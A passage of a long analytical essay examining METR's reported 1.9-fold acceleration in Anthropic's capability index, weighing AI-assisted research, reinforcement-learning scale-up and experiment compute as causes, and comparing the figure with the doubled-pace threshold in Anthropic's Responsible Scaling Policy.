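By October 2026, METR attributed most of the extra speed to AI. A late scale-up of reinforcement learning is also a weaker explanation for that period, because pretraining loss has been falling about twice as fast since April and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

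That improvement may not have come from AI either. OpenAI's loss has also been falling much faster since early 2026, and gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary catching up explains most of the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats this as the explanation other theories have to beat, without claiming it is certainly true. A similar backlog at Anthropic could have made its loss fall faster, and the redactions might hide that backlog.

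If the cause did change from reinforcement learning to AI assistance, the steady pace is a little surprising. The line should have become steeper when AI began to help more, unless the earlier boost was fading at about the same rate. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently, which avoids this coincidence. A late scale-up and other ordinary causes could then account for the 1.5-fold speed-up, and AI for much of the rest.

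OpenAI provides another test, because AI assistance that sped up Anthropic should also have sped up a competitor with similar models. Grendel1209 (2026) makes this argument in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, using research data that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of coding tools, measured in tokens, by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, but it is fairly weak evidence, because a shortage of chips would limit the number of experiments even if AI made each one more useful. Still, the data show that AI use can rise enormously without a similar increase in research.

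A late scale-up of reinforcement learning may well explain part of what happened in late 2025, but it doesn't explain the whole following year well. Anthropic's models improved faster whatever the cause, so this explanation doesn't make METR's measurement wrong, but it does make the measured speed-up weaker evidence of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

### What later scores could show

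The two explanations lead to different forecasts, but another year at 29 AECI points would fit nostalgebraist's argument as well as METR's, because nostalgebraist describes a lasting change to a steeper straight line. The pace should fall only if the gain came from increasing the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, which can't rise forever. *METR time horizons* predicts such a slowdown across the industry in 2026 or 2027, and dprkay thinks the share may already be too high to double again.

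At the current pace, METR's line reaches about 208 points in October 2027. At the old pace, Anthropic would reach about 194. If AI assistance compounds and the pace rises by another half, it would reach about 222. These forecasts are far enough apart that scores from a few models should be enough to tell which is right, provided that Anthropic doesn't change the index again. A score near 222 would be hard to explain by Anthropic's late adoption of a method that OpenAI has used since 2024.

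The industry's record is less useful for this purpose. At 14 points a year from Fable 5 in June, the record would have reached about 168 in November. Fable 5.2 scored 174, or about 171 after allowing for Epoch's revisions. But the record also rises faster when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead, even if no company changes its own pace. Todd describes the same effect in revenue, where Anthropic's has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases.

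WeirdML V2 could be more informative, because reinforcement learning has apparently done little to speed up progress on it. Claude's scores on such tests should eventually start rising faster too if AI is speeding up research in general, including research on pretraining, but should stay close to their earlier trend if the gains come mainly from training on tasks that can be checked automatically.

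The most direct evidence would be the amount of compute that Anthropic and OpenAI used for reinforcement learning in each quarter since 2024. If Anthropic's use rose steeply in late 2025, and the same increase had brought OpenAI a similar gain a year earlier, nostalgebraist would probably be right about how the acceleration began. METR has already seen Anthropic's figures.

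## How much of the speed-up METR attributes to AI

AECI measures only how fast Anthropic's models improve. The scores would look the same whether the cause was more chips, more researchers, an unusually good training method or Claude doing much of the work, so METR had to judge AI's share of the speed-up from other evidence.

Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. When training compute grows at a steady rate, it adds roughly the same number of index points every year, so it could make the line steeper only if it began to grow faster. METR allows for other causes in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

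If AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up, Anthropic would gain about 18 points a year on the index without AI's help, compared with 29 with it and 15.3 before October 2025. If AI accounted for just over half, Anthropic would gain 22 points a year without it. "A majority" could therefore mean that Anthropic would hardly have sped up without AI, or that it would have sped up by more than 40%.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, along with its estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks. The estimates would show how much faster Anthropic's methods improved, and the bottleneck analysis would show how much of that speed-up could have come from faster work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR published no figure for AI's share in individual stages of training, so it is unclear whether AI helped with pretraining as much as with reinforcement learning.

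### What Anthropic's researchers reported

Some of the interviews are public. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes one researcher who said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another credited "claudification" with letting the team try many more experiments at once. A third said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

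These remarks describe a plausible way for AI to speed up research. A researcher may never try an experiment that takes a week to program and has a one-in-ten chance of success, but it becomes worth trying if Claude can program it in an afternoon. In April, however, the people behind Mythos Preview's main advances told Anthropic that AI had not helped them significantly, so either AI's role grew quickly or the two groups did different work. A larger staff can also run more experiments, and the remarks don't separate that effect from Claude's.

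According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI in October still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described only "signs of life." If AI caused most of the speed-up, it did so mainly by helping people.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up from internal models at about 12 times. In April, their average estimate for Mythos Preview had been about four times.

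METR's earlier work gives several reasons to put little weight on such numbers. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, it objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In another survey that month, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed and the same proportions applied to them, their figure of 12 times would correspond to 5.6 to 8 times as much value.

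Gains in speed and gains in value differ partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. In a July analysis of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) considered that AI might make people more than 20 times as fast at writing low-stakes code that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Twenty times as much of that code would be worth one to four times the normal output. METR also mentioned that AI may write longer code to do the same thing, and that researchers may produce some code mainly because it is fun.

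A controlled experiment would avoid self-reports, but it has become hard to run. In a study that METR (2026) described in February, some developers were reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so measuring only the remaining ones would underestimate its effect.

Anthropic could at least have asked a clearer question. After the April survey, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urged the company to define precisely what it was estimating, and suggested that an outside party survey or interview staff, managers and leaders instead. METR's interviews partly followed this suggestion, but the 12-fold number didn't come from a survey of that kind.

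### Why a doubled pace could require a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra gives three reasons why researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast for AI to double Anthropic's overall pace.

Researchers provide only part of the progress. They find better algorithms and model designs, which Anthropic has called compute multipliers because a good one achieves the same result with less computation. A model's capability depends on the compute multipliers times the training compute. If f is the share of ordinary progress that comes from compute multipliers, m is how much faster researchers now find them, and training compute grows as before, then

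overall pace = (1 − f) + f × m.

For the overall pace to double, m must be 1 + 1/f. If compute multipliers normally supply two thirds of progress, researchers must find them 2.5 times as fast, and if they supply half, three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives labor and experiment compute equal importance:

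m = √(labor × experiment compute).

Labor and experiment compute are both measured relative to their old trends. If experiment compute stays on its trend, labor has to rise to m² times its own trend, which gives Cotra's range of four to nine times.

The table starts from a case in the middle of that range, in which AI alone doubles the pace and compute multipliers normally account for two thirds of progress. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

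| Changed assumption | Labor speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 times |
| Compute multipliers supply half of ordinary progress | 9 times |
| Compute multipliers supply all of it | 4 times |
| AI raises the overall pace by half instead of doubling it | 3.1 times |
| Labor counts slightly more than experiments (exponent 0.55) | 5.3 times |
| Labor counts half as much as experiments (exponent 1/3) | 15.6 times |
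| Experiment compute rises by the same factor as labor | 2.5 times |

The formula also assumes that more labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though less and less efficiently. Suppose instead that every idea takes one day to program and one day to run, and that researchers have to wait for each result before they can plan the next experiment. Even if programming took no time, research would go only twice as fast. Then m could never reach 2.5, and no speed-up of researchers would double Anthropic's overall pace.

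The third reason is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose Anthropic's staff normally grows by half every year and its experiment compute doubles, so that labor times experiment compute triples, and that this is just enough to keep progress steady. If the company finds compute multipliers twice as fast, it also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, and labor times compute has to grow ninefold a year. Hiring and chips still supply a factor of three, so AI has to supply another factor of three. A fourfold speed-up from AI would have been enough at the start, but it would have to be sevenfold after six months and twelvefold after a year.

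Those growth rates are invented, but they show why Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold. If ideas are not getting harder to find, the range of four to nine still applies. If Anthropic has hired faster than before, AI has to supply less of the extra labor.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. They would have to do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking. If even a tenth of a researcher's old working time went to things AI can't speed up, such as meetings, the total speed-up stays below ten no matter how fast the rest becomes. A literal tenfold speed-up therefore seems hard to believe while people still do much of the work themselves, although AI may also improve their ideas, which counts as labor in the model.

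Cotra notes that ten times is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement is weak evidence, because other estimates of the required speed-up differ widely. In July, METR guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. In April, Anthropic estimated that the required speed-up was about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain its staff had reported by then. In the model behind the table, that would give labor an exponent of only about a quarter.

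AI's share depends heavily on this choice. Leaving aside that ideas get harder to find, a 12-fold speed-up of researchers would raise the overall pace 2.6-fold if labor and experiments count equally, but only about 1.6-fold if labor's exponent is a quarter. In the second case, AI would account for a little under 60% of a doubling, well short of 80%. The redacted bottleneck analysis could help answer questions like how much experiments matter.

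### More chips for experiments

Cotra assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this. A company whose researchers suddenly produce many more testable ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but according to Barlark's summary of the post, Tadepalli points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

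Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If AI doubles effective labor and the company doubles its research compute, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from labor and 45% from compute. Barlark reports that Tadepalli then splits METR's 80% in the same proportions, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, which leaves 20% for everything else.

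The split depends on how much extra compute Anthropic used. The company has to pay for additional chips or take them away from training and from paying customers. The more expensive each additional chip becomes, the less compute the company adds and the larger AI's share. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. AI's share would also be larger if Anthropic was slow to move its chips, but for it to reach 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the worthwhile adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading AI company were so inattentive to how it uses its compute.

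METR and Tadepalli may disagree partly because they count AI's contribution differently. If Anthropic gave researchers more chips only because AI let them use those chips well, then without AI neither the extra labor nor the extra compute would have existed. METR could reasonably credit AI with both, and Barlark reports that Tadepalli considers this possible. METR's 80% would then be the share of the speed-up that would not have happened without AI, while Tadepalli's 44% would be the share that came from the additional labor alone.

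Tadepalli's split is more useful for forecasts. A company can let a better model do more work almost at once, but it can double its compute for experiments again only by getting more chips and electricity or by using less compute for other purposes. If the past year's gains needed both better models and more compute for experiments, the next doubling of the pace will probably need both too.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its research compute has grown since 2024. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, including the company's compute allocation, and gives current numbers. One set of numbers can't show whether research compute began to grow faster in late 2025, but repeated publication would show any such change in the future.

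### What OpenAI's researchers do with AI

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its researchers use AI, although its figures don't measure what happened at Anthropic. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments with the help of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as coding and experimentation had, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

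OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title, followed on 18 November. It separated inputs, such as agent use, from outputs, such as code and experiments. Agent use has risen steeply. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) values the researchers' agent use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day.

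Agent use is an input, though, and it can grow much faster than the results it produces. OpenAI could show how much the extra use improves results by publishing how much compute its experiments take and how many lead to improvements.

According to Udinmwen, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model). If a researcher's job consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks like these and people had to do every failed task from scratch, the agents could make the researcher at most 1.9 times as fast. The real gain is probably larger, since agents can also help with tasks they can't finish alone, but 1.9 is far below Cotra's figure of ten.

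OpenAI's data therefore make similar claims of a tenfold speed-up less convincing, but they are weaker evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. The two companies use different models, and the self-reports from Anthropic concern internal models that may be better at research than the ones OpenAI tested.

### Which part of the feedback loop became stronger

If AI did speed up Anthropic's research, the effect could grow through a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three steps. More capable models provide more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The loop accelerates without extra compute only if the combined effect of the three steps is strong enough.

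Davidson thinks the evidence is most informative about the first step, because a moderate rise in capability apparently led to a large rise in useful labor. If the staff's numbers are comparable, their speed-up rose from fourfold to 12-fold between April and October, while METR's line rose by about 15 points. But the public evidence for this step relies more on self-reports than the evidence for any other step.

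For the second step, Davidson argues that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace through additional labor while compute kept growing at its old rate. If a shortage of compute held research back as strongly as some economists believe, the extra labor would have made little difference. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could set in later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers might not discover them without larger training runs. METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months counts somewhat against both concerns.

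Tadepalli's argument weakens this part of Davidson's case. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, then labor and compute both rose, and even someone who believes in a strict bottleneck would have expected faster progress. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can use more chips for experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

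The third step becomes more important if AI did not cause the speed-up. Some of the recent gains came from each unit of research effort producing more capability than before, for example through reinforcement learning. Someone who rejects METR's 80% but accepts that Anthropic sped up should therefore conclude that research effort produces more capability than they thought. This would also make AI's future contributions more valuable, provided that the increase lasts and did not come from a method that a company can adopt only once.

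Davidson sees moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research, and much stronger evidence that this point will come sooner than expected. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, a pace he thinks the world could not handle.

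## What a 1.9-fold rate on well-specified tasks means

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up covers only well-specified tasks, which are just part of AI research. AI can take over that research completely only if it learns to do every part of it.

### Work with and without an answer key

A task is well specified if its instructions contain everything a newcomer needs and a fixed rule decides whether the result is good enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's test tasks this way, as self-contained problems with success criteria that a program can check. One example, according to Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen, is to train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. The AI gets written instructions and submits a solution, which another program scores, perhaps by counting how many new items the classifier sorts correctly.

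Choosing what to study next is a research task that is not well specified. Suppose a team leader has to decide whether ten people should spend the next three months on better training data or on a new model design. There is no known right answer to check the decision against. The results arrive months later, and the team never finds out what the rejected project would have produced, so even a success doesn't prove that the leader chose well. OpenAI wrote in September that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

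A well-specified task can still be very hard. "Make this program twice as fast without changing its output" fits in one sentence, and a script can grade the result, but it could take an expert weeks.

Benchmarks favor well-specified tasks because grading by hand is slow. METR makes about a thousand test runs to measure one model. If an expert needed half an hour to judge each run, grading would take about three months of full-time work, and a second expert might give different marks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the need for mechanical grading biases benchmarks toward clear-cut problems and away from the messiness of real work.

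Reinforcement learning has the same bias, because the model needs a reward for each of its many practice attempts. A program can easily reward correct mathematical answers and code that passes its checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train models on this way, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

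Models therefore train most on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, so a rise in their benchmark scores probably overstates their gains on other work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

### Five paraphrases of the result

METR's figure of 1.9 compares two speeds of improvement, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are twice as capable as before. "Twice as capable" also has no clear meaning on the index, because the index's zero is arbitrary.

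The measurement supports a lead over the old trend. After a year of gaining 29 points instead of 15.3, Anthropic's best model is 13.7 points higher than the old trend would have put it. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.15, that lead would raise a score of 50% to 89%.

The index measures the models that Anthropic produces, and researchers are only one input to those, so the measurement doesn't show that the company's staff are twice as productive either. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work at least fourfold to double the overall pace. Faster coding alone might not achieve that. Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined how work other than coding limits the gain.

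METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured productivity more directly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned a model (gave an existing model further training). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

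The 1.8 figure is close to 1.9 only by coincidence. Both groups had AI help, so 1.8 is the advantage of one Claude model over another released four months earlier. The study doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, whose results can be graded by timing. A researcher who finishes such tasks 1.8 times as fast still has to decide which scripts are worth speeding up.

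The index measures how high the models score, not how many launches there are, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's products arrive twice as often. Anthropic could gain 29 points in a year with two launches that each add 14.5 points or ten that each add 2.9. METR's analysis also included models that never became products. More launches wouldn't necessarily mean more useful products. In a discussion of Kwa's analysis, one commenter wrote that their company can test more product ideas with AI but finds good ones about as often as before.

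"AI doubled the pace" is closer to METR's view but still overstates it. The index can't show a cause, so the claim depends on METR's separate judgment that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Even if that is right, AI raised the pace from about 18 points a year to 29, a factor of only 1.6. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. It would be accurate to say that the pace roughly doubled and that METR thinks AI is now the main reason.

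METR measured one change of slope, and a single doubling doesn't show that the pace will keep doubling, which is the claim with the largest consequences.

### A steady higher pace and a rising pace

METR's line is straight after October 2025. If Anthropic stays on it, its models will gain 29 points every year, which is faster than before but no longer accelerating. If AI speeds up research more and more, the line should curve upward.

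The table compares METR's steady pace with a pace that rises evenly. The rising pace starts at the old 15.3 points a year in October 2025 and increases just enough to produce the same 29-point gain by October 2026.

| Date | Total gain at a steady pace | Total gain at a rising pace | Yearly rate reached by the rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14.5 | 11.1 | 29.0 |
| October 2026 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 42.7 |
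| April 2027 | 43.5 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| October 2027 | 58.0 | 85.4 | 70.1 |

During the first year, the two are never more than 3.4 points apart, which is about the margin of error of a single model's score. The scores up to October 2026 therefore can't show whether Anthropic is holding steady at a higher pace or still accelerating. By October 2027 the difference would be 27 points, and scores from a few models would be enough to tell which. Even the rising pace in the table grows only 1.6-fold between October 2026 and October 2027, so it doesn't double every year.

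Some forecasts assume that the acceleration continues. Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and Mowshowitz extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, in perhaps less than a year. Both call the extrapolation naive, and it needs a theory of how strongly each better model speeds up work on the next.

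METR found no obvious bottleneck to continued acceleration, which makes it more plausible but doesn't show that the pace is still rising. Growing help from AI wouldn't show that either because, as Cotra points out, that help has to grow just to keep the pace steady.

### From index points to task length

A straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length because of how METR calculates time horizons. In the version that Fithian uses as a baseline, an AI's chance p of completing a task follows the formula

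log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, α is the AI's ability, and β is how much harder a task becomes for AI when t doubles. At the 50% horizon, the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log₂(t) = α/β. The horizon therefore doubles each time α rises by β. The ECI also describes ability through the odds of success, so if index points rise in step with α, the horizon doubles each time the index rises by a fixed number of points.

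Epoch AI's mapping was roughly five points per doubling of the time horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used AECI instead and found that it explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% time horizon. The paper predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. The two models were about 4.5 points apart on AECI, which is roughly four points per doubling.

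| Points per doubling | Index points a year | Task length doubles every | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.3 | 3.9 months | 8-fold |
| 5 | 29 | 2.1 months | 56-fold |
| 4 | 15.3 | 3.1 months | 14-fold |
| 4 | 29 | 1.7 months | 152-fold |

The last row is probably too high, because the four-point mapping comes from Anthropic's April scale and the company has since stretched the upper part of that scale. The same models are now more points apart, so each doubling should take more points.

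Both mappings also go beyond what METR could test when they were calculated. The longest task in METR's set took 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the prediction of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview at a 50% success rate was an extrapolation. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizon was 5.5 hours, well within the range METR could check.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because METR would then underestimate how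 much longer those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the problem, so an eight-hour task in the set is not the same as a day's work by someone who already knows the project.

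A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI given many tasks near its horizon may therefore fail some of them however often it tries.

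### Why equal multiples of length are not equally hard

The baseline formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, but Fithian and Nguyen found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. They had replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve that could follow the data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t)).

The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability lets a model complete many longer tasks. The new version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the baseline.

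Fithian and Nguyen also plotted their estimates of ability α directly, rescaled to fit METR's chart, without using the curve to convert them back into human time. The points almost coincided with METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than Fithian and Nguyen's corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore have been tracking general ability on a scale labeled in hours. That would help explain why AECI, which measures much the same thing, predicts METR's horizons so well, but it would also make the close fit weaker evidence about the true length of the tasks.

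The relation could change again for tasks longer than a day. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why new, longer tasks should follow the same nearly straight pattern. If difficulty hardly increased between one day and one week, a modest gain on the index would multiply the horizon several times. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the horizon could barely grow even as the index kept rising by 29 points a year.

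Longer tasks are also harder to time. METR had no usable human measurements for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Paying several people to spend a month each on the same problem would be expensive, and some of them would fail.

### METR's update of 20 November

For their November study of public models, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended work to METR's task set, along with tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

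Progress continued on tasks that a program can grade. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

At five index points per doubling, this is about 17 points a year, closer to Anthropic's old pace than to its new one. It doesn't contradict METR's 1.9, because the November trend covers models from several companies, but it suggests that Anthropic's recent slope is a poor guide to how quickly task lengths are growing across the industry. The absolute length also casts doubt on the AECI mapping, which had predicted a 40-hour horizon for Mythos Preview in April. GPT-6 Astra is later and stronger, so by that mapping its horizon should have been well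 beyond a work week. The new tasks may simply be harder for their length than the old ones.

METR also tested work that needs judgment. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the proposals. A good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing, and only someone who understands the field can tell whether it does. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another exercise, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

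Models still improved at evaluation design. METR rated models from a year ago as clearly below the bar and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar." That seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful and with Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar. The explanation may be that a proposal can be competent enough for a borderline rating without being one METR would use.

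Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said researchers need to do much more work to fully understand the models' abilities.

OpenAI found a similar gap. Newsroom America writes that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set, which is easier to check. Naam compared the 80% time horizons predicted from models' ECI scores with the horizons for the same models in internal data from OpenAI and Google. The predictions were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

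The size of that gap may be misleading, because employees sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to solve 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, which it might manage only on very short ones. But impossible tasks don't easily explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the predictions did. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. The growth may have been slower because employees gave harder work to the better models.

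This difference between level and growth also determines how far METR's 1.9 applies outside well-specified tasks. If models' horizon on messy work is always one thirtieth of their horizon on benchmarks, both horizons double equally often, and a 1.9-fold speed-up on one means the same speed-up on the other. If the horizon on messy work grows more slowly, the speed-up there could be much smaller than 1.9. Naam's comparison suggests that it does grow more slowly for OpenAI's models, but Anthropic has published no comparable data.

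METR's evaluation-design exercise can't settle this, because its two ratings, a year apart, don't show the rate of improvement before October 2025. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

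## How the figure compares with Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

The gap between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety rules use a doubled pace as a threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July covers AI systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic checks for this only in AI research, because models are probably strongest there and progress is easier to assess.

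### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model in November, is close to being able to do this.

Anthropic also meets the threshold if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration". This requires the company to "observe or expect" progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" at double both the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed without them. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity.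 Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

Two footnotes define "extended" as lasting at least three model generations, and double the rate as making as much progress in one year as in two years at the baseline. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow about 81-fold in a year, because two such years multiply nine by nine. If each index point corresponds to the same multiplication of effective scale, METR's 1.9 corresponds to a 65-fold gain in a year, and the ends of its interval, 1.5 and 2.8, to 27-fold and 470-fold gains.

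Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace. The 12-fold speed-up its staff reported therefore doesn't meet the threshold by itself.

### Which earlier pace has to double

METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, about 15.3 AECI points a year, and its later slope is 29 points a year. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended pace, which may be higher than the average but can't be lower. The policy also leaves room for disagreement about when AI's contributions became significant. The table shows how the required pace changes with the baseline.

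| Baseline | Points a year | Pace needed for a doubling | Ratio at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's average | 15.3 | 30.6 | 1.9 |
| METR's average, if AI already supplied 5% of it | 14.5 | 29.1 | 2.0 |
| A fastest stretch 10% above METR's average | 16.8 | 33.7 | 1.7 |
| Today's pace without AI, if AI causes 80% of the speed-up | 18.0 | 36.1 | 1.6 |
| A pace 1.5 times METR's average, reached without significant AI help | 23.0 | 45.9 | 1.3 |

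A 5% correction for early AI help is enough to raise the ratio from 1.9 to 2. That correction is plausible because engineers were already using coding assistants in 2025, though Anthropic may not consider such a contribution significant enough to adjust for.

The fourth row depends on what "the rate we'd expect" means. It could be either a forecast from the old trend or the pace Anthropic would have today if AI stopped helping. The forecast seems the better reading, because if the baseline were today's pace without AI, any doubling would be due to AI by definition, and Anthropic would not need a separate condition about the cause.

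The last row poses the biggest problem for the view that the threshold is close. If factors other than AI largely started the acceleration, as METR thinks probable, part of the faster period may count as progress without significant AI contributions. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could even count as three generations, depending on Anthropic's definition. Anthropic would then have to double a pace that had already risen, and 29 points a year would fall far short.

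### Capability and cause

"Aggregate capabilities" covers more than METR measured. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. If messier work made up half of the aggregate and had sped up only 1.3-fold, and the other half had sped up 1.9-fold, the overall speed-up would be 1.6-fold. Anthropic's policy doesn't prescribe a measure, but the company has used AECI for this purpose in its system cards, so METR's choice of index at least matches Anthropic's practice.

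The condition about the cause is easier to satisfy, because Anthropic needs only to find it plausible that AI contributed substantially. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the speed-up goes further than that, and even Tadepalli's lower figure of 44% might be enough. But the policy lists compute among the other explanations, and Anthropic has been buying a great deal of it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's third-quarter loss to that spending. It would help to know how much of the spending went to research and how much to serving customers, but the total doesn't show this.

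### Why 1.9 falls on neither side of the line

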